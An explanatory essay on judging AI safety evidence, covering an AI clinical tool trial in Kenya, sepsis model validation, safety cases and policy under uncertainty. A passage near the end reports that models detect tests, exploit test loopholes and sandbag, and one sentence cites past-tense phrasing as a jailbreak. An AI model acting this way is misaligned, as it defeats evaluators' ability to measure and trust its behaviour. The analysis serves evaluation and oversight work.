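By the audit's figures, 78 of every 1,000 consultations included a harmful recommendation, and in 46 of them it reached the final notes. Most of these concerns were minor. One of the trial's researchers points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many people go to a clinic with illnesses that get better without treatment. A wrong prescription for a cold is an error, but the patient will probably recover anyway. The audit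 examined the first version of the tool and the trial tested the second, so the rate of harmful advice may have changed between them.

The effect of good advice is diluted in the same way. Physicians found diagnostic errors in about a third of visits without the tool, but treatment failed in only 2 percent, so most of those errors can't have led to a failure. Even if 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors meant 16 percent fewer treatment failures, the failure rate would fall only from 2.0 to about 1.7 percent. A trial would need roughly 80,000 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop, if we allow for clustering as the researchers did. They had planned their trial to detect a drop from 2 percent to 1.

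In the trial, experts rated 2,000 sets of notes, and the odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.7 times as high with the tool. Patients' health showed no clear change in the same clinics over the same months. The error study is good evidence that officers' notes improved, but a hospital can't cite it to show that patients will be healthier.

### Harms too rare for the trial

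The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events (27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths). Independent reviewers judged that the tool had caused none of them. With no such tool-caused events among 4,693 patients, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit on their rate of about 1 in 1,600 patients.

Penda has about 400,000 visits a year. If the tool's advice led to a death or hospitalisation in 1 visit in 10,000, that would be 40 patients a year, and a trial of this size would have a 63 percent chance of including none of these cases. At 1 in 5,000, or 80 patients a year, the chance would still be 39 percent. The trial could therefore miss the harms that most worry doctors, such as a case of meningitis that the tool accepts as flu.

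Clustering makes the limit weaker still. The rule of three assumes that patients are independent, but an officer who trusts the tool too much will do so with patient after patient. Statisticians allow for this with the *design effect*

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of patients per officer, here about 90, and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of one officer's patients. Dividing the number of patients by the design effect gives the number of independent patients who would provide the same information. When they planned the trial, Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.006.

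| Correlation within an officer's patients | Design effect | Equivalent independent patients | Upper limit on related harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,693 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 0.006 | 1.5 | 3,100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 860 | 1 in 290 |
| 1 | 90 | 52 | 1 in 18 |

The last row shows the extreme case where the tool harms either all of an officer's patients or none, so the trial has in effect tested 52 officers. The planned figure of 1.5 was for treatment failure, most of which has nothing to do with AI. Harm from over-reliance could well be more clustered, since it depends on the officer's habits, but nobody has measured it.

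These limits also depend on the reviewers' ability to recognise harm caused by the tool. When a patient with pneumonia is admitted to hospital, it is hard to say whether different advice would have prevented the admission. Comparing the two groups avoids this problem because it requires no judgement about individual cases. In the group with the tool, 14 patients were hospitalised or died, compared with 17 in the other group. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the confidence interval runs from 0.30 to 1.94. The data are therefore compatible with the tool preventing most of these events or nearly doubling them, and a near doubling would mean three or four more per 1,000 patients. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients.

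The researchers nevertheless state in the abstract that the tool "was safe", though in the discussion they warn readers not to treat the absence of a difference as evidence of equal safety. They had not set a margin beforehand for how much worse the tool could acceptably be, whereas the Swedish researchers had set one for their trial of AI-supported breast screening. Without such a margin, a trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one.

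Patients can also be harmed when the tool gives good advice but the officer never sees it. Korom and colleagues describe an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died during the first month of the error study. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen, but alerts did not yet appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them. The case came to light through Penda's voluntary safety reports, which numbered only 12 in ten weeks. One such case shows that the deployed system can fail even when its advice is right.

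### Wrong advice on purpose

Researchers can't knowingly give real patients wrong advice, so they study its effects with *vignettes*, which are descriptions of cases. In a randomised experiment that Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023, 457 clinicians made diagnoses from vignettes. Advice from a systematically biased model cut their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, according to Sebin and Karaman Sebin. Images that explained the model's advice did not significantly reduce this loss. This is evidence against the idea that a doctor who can see a model's reasons will catch its mistakes.

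Because the researchers controlled the advice, the experiment supports the causal claim that biased advice makes clinicians less accurate. It doesn't show how often real systems give such advice, which affects whether a system helps or harms accuracy overall. Suppose good advice raised accuracy by 3 percentage points and bad advice lowered it by 11.3. The system would then lower accuracy overall if more than about 21 percent of its advice was bad.

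Vignettes leave out much of what happens in a clinic. A participant who doubts the advice can't examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, so vignettes may exaggerate the harm from wrong advice. They also omit the pressure of a full waiting room or of having already dismissed fifty alerts that day, which could make wrong advice more harmful or lead clinicians to ignore it altogether. In the panel's audit in Kenya, officers changed nothing in response to the tool in 62 percent of consultations.

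Vignettes that test a model alone also leave out the clinician's response. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) had physicians rate the answers that five models and Kenyan clinicians wrote to 507 vignettes. Such a test can show that a model gives poor advice, which is a good reason not to deploy it, but it can't show whether clinicians would follow good advice.

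### How a systematic review works

A study of one tool in one network of clinics can't show what medical AI does in general. A systematic review is meant to stop reviewers from picking the studies that suit them. Before they start, the reviewers write down their question, the kinds of study they will include and how they will analyse them. They often register this protocol publicly so that others can see any later change.

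Reviewers then search for studies. *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows* searched four databases with a string that required a term for language models, one for real-world use, one for a medical setting and one for the type of study. The reviewers also checked the reference lists of the papers they selected. A search like this returns mostly irrelevant papers. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* began with 11,711 records and kept 40 articles, of which 19 reported trial results and 21 were protocols. Protocols are useful because they reveal planned trials whose results may never have been published.

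The reviewers next check each study against a list of known weaknesses, such as assessors who knew which patients had the AI system, or a large share of patients who dropped out. If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers combine the results in a *meta-analysis*, a weighted average in which more precise studies count for more. Often the studies differ too much to combine. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* dropped a planned meta-analysis because the patients, tools and outcomes varied too much.

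The infectious disease review excluded preprints, conference abstracts and studies that were not in English. This keeps out some poor work, but it would also exclude a short conference abstract from a hospital that tried a tool and found it useless.

### Nineteen trials among 4,609 studies

*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025, more than three a day.

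| What the study used | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |
| Real patient data in a prospective randomised trial | 19 | 0.4% |

The last row is a subset of the row above it. The Kenyan trial was published in June 2026, too late to be included in the search. At least a quarter of the studies had samples smaller than 30. If a study of 30 cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10 percent.

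The models did better than humans in 33 percent of 1,046 direct comparisons. The result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how well trained the humans were, so 33 percent is not the chance that a model will beat a doctor. If researchers had run more exam-style comparisons against students, the overall figure would have been different even with the same models.

The review used language models to help sort the studies, which is reasonable with so many papers but adds a source of error. A few misclassified trials would noticeably change the count of 19 but would hardly affect the conclusion that randomised trials are a tiny share of the literature.

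*Large language models in healthcare quality management* reports that an earlier review of 519 studies found that only 5 percent used real patient data. The rise to 23 percent in the later review may partly reflect better research, but the two reviews may have searched differently or defined "real patient data" differently. In mental health, *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* reports that some prospective studies in real settings are beginning to appear, in a field that has relied mostly on indirect tests.

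### What pooling can't repair

Combining studies reduces random error, but it doesn't reduce any error that the studies share. Suppose a tool has no effect on patients, and 25 studies each overstate its benefit by 5 percentage points because they all rate notes instead of measuring patient outcomes. Each study has a margin of error of 10 points, so none is convincing on its own. Averaging all 25 gives a benefit of 5 points with a margin of only 2, which looks like firm proof of a benefit that doesn't exist. Reviewers can warn readers about the flaw in their appraisal, but they can't recover outcomes that the studies didn't measure.

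Pooling trials should be most useful for rare harms, because it combines more patients than any single trial could enrol. The 19 primary care trials had a median of 335 participants. If half the participants in a trial of that size had the AI system and none came to harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm would be about 1 in 56. Pooling would lower that limit only if all the trials had measured the same harm in the same way. A trial that did not record wrong prescriptions adds nothing to an estimate of how often they happen, however many patients it had.

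### The sepsis model that outsiders tested

One careful outside study can be stronger evidence than many that share the developer's assumptions. An example is the 2021 external validation by Wong and colleagues of Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They measured a score of 0.63, where Epic had claimed 0.76 to 0.83. The score is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. The model would rank about four in five such pairs correctly by Epic's figures, but fewer than two in three by the study's.

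The model generated alerts for 18 percent of hospitalisations but only a third of sepsis cases. If 70 of every 1,000 hospitalised patients develop sepsis, staff would get alerts about 180 patients, of whom about 23 would have it. They would get no alert about the other 47 patients with sepsis. Alerts for 180 patients chosen at random would find about 13 cases, so the model had some predictive value, but it produced nearly seven false alarms for each case it found.

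Part of such a gap can come from which predictions a developer counts. By the time doctors suspect sepsis, they have ordered blood tests and antibiotics, and those orders may be among the data a model uses. Including predictions made after that point improves the model's score, but those predictions give doctors no new information. A hospital that reads a developer's figures should therefore ask when the model made its predictions.

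The validation gave Epic good reason to stop selling the one-size-fits-all version, as it later did, even though the study did not show that the model had injured anyone. As Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out, an external validation can identify a hazard without establishing harm in routine care. Doctors may have recognised many of the patients the model missed, and they may have ignored its false alarms or lost time on them. Finding out whether the alerts helped or harmed patients would have required comparing patients whose doctors received them with patients whose doctors did not.

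## Judging safety when the kinds of evidence disagree

A hospital deciding whether to keep a sepsis model may have the vendor's accuracy figures, a disappointing outside validation, a few complaints from nurses and a theoretical reason to expect trouble. It needs a way to combine this evidence. Medical researchers rank studies by design. Two philosophers have proposed that a causal claim needs evidence of both a mechanism and a difference in outcomes. Safety engineers write an argument in which each piece of evidence supports a particular claim.

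### Ranking studies by design

Many groups that write medical guidelines rate their evidence with GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. For each outcome, such as deaths within a month, they rate their certainty about a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low. According to *Core GRADE 4* (2025), part of a new simplified version, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from other studies of treatments starts at low. Users lower the rating if the studies are open to bias, contradict each other, are imprecise, or concern patients or outcomes other than those in question. They also lower it if they suspect that unfavourable results went unpublished, for instance when the evidence comes from small, industry-funded studies.

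Users can judge imprecision against the smallest difference that would matter to patients. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues explain that users lower the rating if the 95 percent confidence interval crosses that threshold. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, the interval ran from about 9 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to 2 more. If 4 fewer failures would matter, the result is too imprecise for a high rating. If it would take at least 10 fewer to matter, the result is precise enough to show that the tool makes no important difference.

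Users can raise the certainty rating of a non-randomised study if the effect is large. By a common convention, a twofold change in risk raises it by one level and a fivefold change by two. This would raise the rating for the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes with Waymo's driverless cars from low to high. With the lower human crash rate that Teoh and colleagues found for San Francisco, the reduction is 71 percent. That change is more than twofold but less than fivefold, so the rating would rise only to moderate.

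GRADE rates certainty about the size of an effect. A single incident has no comparison group, so it gets a very low rating, even though one well-documented incident can prove that a kind of failure happens. People who treat GRADE ratings as a general measure of quality will therefore throw away good evidence that such failures happen.

### When a few cases are enough

The Dutch epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke defended case reports in a 2001 article. He argued that they are good at revealing new problems but also raise many false alarms, so doctors need them for discovery and need other studies to test what they suggest. In a later paper he reversed the usual ranking of evidence when the goal is discovery, putting case reports at the top.

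In June 1981, doctors reported a rare pneumonia in five young men in Los Angeles, the first published account of what became known as AIDS. Five cases were enough to cause alarm because previously healthy people almost never got that pneumonia. The same reasoning applies to machine learning. We learn little when a model misses one small tumour, because radiologists often miss them too. But one report of a model finding a tumour in a blank image is enough to reveal a fault that no radiologist has.

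A few cases can establish that a treatment works. Paul Glasziou and three colleagues asked in the *BMJ* in 2007 when randomised trials are unnecessary. One of their examples is a way to get a bead out of a child's nose, in which a parent blocks the clear nostril and blows into the child's mouth. If a bead that has been stuck for two hours comes out within ten seconds, doctors don't need a control group to conclude that the method worked. As a rule of thumb, they suggested that if the rate of an outcome differs more than tenfold between treated and untreated patients, the treatment very probably has a real effect. A hidden characteristic of the patients could produce a tenfold ratio on its own only if it were at least ten times as common in one group as in the other and also raised the rate at least tenfold.

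This rule doesn't work for counts of reports, because people report some events more readily than others. In adverse event reports about defibrillators, the ratio of unnecessary shocks between the two types was more than 17, but it was about 1.6 in randomised trials. Glasziou and his colleagues meant the rule for outcomes that a doctor sees in every patient, and it is safe to use only when outcomes are seen in nearly every case.

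### Mechanism and difference

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the outcome and evidence of a mechanism that connects them. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness of the other. A difference in outcomes may come from a difference between the patients, and another effect of the same treatment may outweigh the effect of a real mechanism.

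Heart drugs are a famous example of the second problem. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack often precede sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. In a trial reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats but increased deaths. A vendor uses the same reasoning when it argues that a model must help patients because it finds more disease.

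Critics of the Russo-Williamson thesis argue that it is too strict, since surgeons used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked. Its defenders answer that researchers need only show that some mechanism exists, and that a large, well-run trial can help to show this. This answers the objection but makes the thesis much less strict, because a single good trial might then satisfy both requirements.

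The thesis is most useful for machine learning when someone wants to apply a result in a new setting. We can count Waymo's crashes without knowing why there are so few. But to judge whether the rate would stay low in a snowy city, we would need to know which of the car's abilities keep it low and whether snow affects them.

### How a safety case works

A safety case can use all of this evidence without ranking it. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A *claim* is a true-or-false statement about a property of a system. *Evidence* is facts that people can trust, such as test results. An *argument* is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Engineers start with a top-level claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, then split it into smaller claims until they can support each one directly.

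The use of safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems now need a safety case before they can enter service.

Older safety cases assumed a precise specification, a stable design and known ways of failing. Lee and colleagues argue that modern AI systems often lack all three. Developers discover what a model can do only after training it. Assessors may have no correct answers to compare the model's outputs with, so they argue that the model is no worse than what it replaces. A supplier may also change the model without telling the hospital that uses it.

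Lee and colleagues therefore offer a template for safety cases with ready-made types of claim, argument and evidence. The three types of claim include claims about what a model can do, and the five types of argument include comparing a system with another and explaining what causes a failure. The seven families of evidence include expert judgement, formal methods and records of use. Lee and colleagues also combine these types into patterns for common problems, such as keeping a safety case valid when the model changes.

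### A hospital model, worked through

In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to look for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays from its emergency department. The model moves suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue, and a radiologist eventually reads every X-ray. The hospital wants to claim that delays caused by the system seriously harm fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients.

The theoretical worry is distribution shift. The developer trained the model on X-rays from fixed scanners, but a tenth of the hospital's patients are too ill to stand and are X-rayed in bed with a portable scanner.

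There are also two incident reports. In one, the model missed a collapsed lung on a portable X-ray, and the patient waited five hours. In the other, the model found a collapsed lung, but the queueing software had crashed, so the X-ray stayed at the back of the queue. Both patients recovered.

Finally, the hospital has monitored a year of use. Because radiologists read every X-ray, it knows how often the model missed something that they found:

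| Scanner | Patients | Collapsed lungs | Missed by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 36,000 | 300 | 15 (5%) |
| Portable | 4,000 | 100 | 25 (25%) |

No patient came to serious harm through a delay.

The theoretical worry alone shows only that nobody knows how well the model works on portable X-rays. The first incident proves that it can miss a collapsed lung on one, and the monitoring shows that it does so five times as often as on other X-rays. That still doesn't prove that the scanner causes the misses, because a collapsed lung is harder to see when the patient is lying down. The engineers therefore take the 100 portable X-rays that showed a collapsed lung, adjust the contrast to match the fixed scanners, change nothing else and run the model again. It now finds 18 of the 25 it had missed, and still finds the other 75. The hospital then has evidence of both a difference in outcomes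 and a mechanism, as Russo and Williamson require.

The second incident is evidence against the system, which had no alarm for a crashed queue, but not against the model, which was right about the X-ray.

The hospital also wants to know whether patients are better off. Before it introduced the model, patients with a collapsed lung waited an average of an hour for a radiologist to read the X-ray. They now wait 25 minutes if the model finds the problem and 75 minutes if it doesn't, because other X-rays overtake theirs. The average has fallen to 30 minutes, but the 40 patients the model missed probably waited longer than they would have without it.

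| Claim | Evidence | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| With fixed scanners, delays seriously harm fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients | No such harm in 36,000 patients | Yes; the upper limit is 1 in 12,000 |
| The same is true with the portable scanner | No such harm in 4,000 patients | No; the upper limit is 1 in 1,300 |
| Contrast causes most of the extra misses | The repeated run | Yes |
| Staff will notice if the queue crashes | The second incident | No, until the hospital adds an alarm |
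| Patients with collapsed lungs wait less on average | Waiting times before and after | Probably, though other changes may have helped |

The hospital can therefore defend the narrower claim that the model is safe to use with fixed scanners once an alarm is in place. Portable X-rays would go straight to a radiologist. To support the claim for portable X-rays by counting harms alone, the hospital would need 30,000 patients without a serious harm, which would take seven and a half years. A faster argument would be that corrected portable X-rays have about the same miss rate as fixed ones, so they should lead to harm about as rarely. But this assumes that a delay harms both groups of patients equally, and patients who are too ill to stand may suffer more from it. Writing the argument down exposes the assumption so that a doctor can check it.

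The hospital used the incident reports to find two faults that it could fix. A GRADE panel would still make little use of those reports and would give the waiting-time comparison a low rating.

### Whether safety cases make systems safer

There is little evidence that writing a safety case makes a system safer, however thorough the case looks. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found hardly any research on whether the money and effort spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere. The main review of how well safety cases work relied on published literature, little of it systematic, and on interviews in which people assessed their own work. Habli and colleagues described reports of successful projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes". They work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, so they had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

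Nancy Leveson goes further and argues that safety cases may do harm, because engineers who must argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. The review shows that a safety case can fail badly, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether another method would have found the danger.

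Habli and colleagues point out that most safety methods lack such evidence, since no company will build the same system twice to compare two methods. They want researchers to test safety cases against alternatives such as detailed compulsory standards, and to study how engineers use safety cases. Until then, a regulator has good reason to treat a safety case as a way to find gaps, and to have an outsider argue against it. In the invented hospital, an outsider might ask whether radiologists also miss some of the collapsed lungs that the model misses. If they do, the monitoring undercounts the model's misses.

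### From tests to use

A developer releasing a new frontier model doesn't have a year of monitored use to put in a safety case, so it has to rely mostly on tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between results in tests and in the world the "evaluation gap".

Part of the gap arises because tests often don't measure what they are supposed to. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can pick the right answer by a shortcut that wouldn't work with a real patient. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of models further trained to sound warm. These models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals, with errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on standard tests. Testers also can't foresee everything users will try. Researchers got past some models' safeguards, for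 example, by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

*A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, gives similar reasons, though it draws on the same report. The National Academies add that machine-learning researchers usually test only the model's accuracy, not the whole deployed system.

Even an accurate test gives the wrong overall failure rate if its mix of cases differs from real use. The National Academies propose dividing a task into scenarios and keeping the risk tolerable across a range of possible mixes. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in 0.1 percent of routine conversations and 5 percent of emergencies. If emergencies make up between 1 and 10 percent of its use, the overall rate is between about 0.15 and 0.6 percent. A developer who can't predict the mix can plan for the higher figure. But this works only if the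 list of scenarios is complete and the model behaves in real use as it did in the tests.

Models increasingly break that last condition. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. In experiments, some have also deliberately done worse in a test than they could, which researchers call *sandbagging*. If a model recognises a share *q* of its tests and fails at different rates depending on whether it does,

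measured failure rate = *q* × rate when it recognises the test + (1 − *q*) × rate when it does not

Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 2 percent of the time otherwise. The measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.2 percent, a tenth of the rate in real use. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety if the model recognises some of the tests. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1 percent on the failure rate, but if only 300 of those tests went unrecognised, the limit for real use is 1 percent.

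Testers can't easily correct for this, because they don't know *q*. They can count how often a model writes that it may be in a test, but Anthropic's investigation of its models' break-ins showed that such statements can be misleading. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, because testers who try hard to provoke failures may see far more of them than users do.

Some developers argue that they don't need to estimate how often a model would cause a certain kind of harm, such as a serious cyberattack, because it is unable to. If that is true, it doesn't matter whether the model recognises tests or what users ask of it. But the usual evidence is that the model failed at the harmful task in tests, and a model that deliberately underperformed would fail too. The argument also no longer holds once models are capable enough, and developers then need evidence about how they behave.

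### Acting before the evidence is complete

Governments have to decide about frontier models despite these gaps. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Rules adopted early may be useless or even harmful, but people may get hurt while governments wait for conclusive evidence. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that a United Nations panel described the same problem in July. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first group and co-chairs the panel, so this isn't independent confirmation.

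In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, and 16 others called for evidence-based AI policy, in which any "highly committal policy" would require a high standard of evidence for the risks it addresses. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that such a standard can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and nobody can have data on a disaster that has never happened. The paper also notes that tobacco companies and opponents of climate action demanded more research to delay regulation.

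A calculation supports part of their reply. If developers had released 100 frontier models without a catastrophe, the rule of three would still allow a risk of up to 3 percent per release, even if no new model were more capable than the last. But the same record is also compatible with a risk of zero, so it can't justify strict rules either.

The example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it was lost, works less well as a case where the record looked good until disaster struck. Seven earlier shuttle flights had come back with damage in the type of joint that failed. Better use of the existing evidence might have saved the crew, which is an argument for collecting and analysing near misses rather than for acting without data.

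Casper and colleagues recommend something similar. They distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with a system, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it, such as requirements to register a model or report incidents. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules now. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 process measures they list, while Britain and the United States had adopted one each. California has since begun to require reports of some incidents.

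Bommasani and 19 co-authors then published a fuller proposal in *Science* in July 2025. They too mention the tobacco industry's tactics, and they ask governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. The two groups therefore agree on much of what to do first.

They could also agree that the evidence a rule needs should depend on its cost. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion. A reporting duty that costs $10 million is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the disaster, but a ban that costs $2 billion would need more than a 1 in 5 chance. Those chances are hard to estimate. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the *Science* article, and Sayash Kapoor have argued that probabilities for risks from human-level AI aren't meaningful, because there are no past data to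 calibrate them with. Anyone who accepts this will find it hard to justify an expensive rule before any harm occurs, but people who fear an irreversible disaster will reply that the data would arrive too late.

The same disagreement arises over who bears the burden of proof. Wang and colleagues argue that before anyone uses a system that predicts people's behaviour, its developers should have to justify it. A regulator could require the same of developers of frontier models, but they would then have to rely on the tests whose results may not hold in real use.

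Process rules also have drawbacks. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration negligible, which seems fair, but some of their other measures are more demanding. They want courts to be able to compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, so that careless companies lose lawsuits. But the fear of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to write down as little as possible, as McGregor found with incident records. Casper and colleagues recognise this and would make the documents compulsory, but a law that requires a risk assessment can't easily make a company's engineers write candidly about what worries them.
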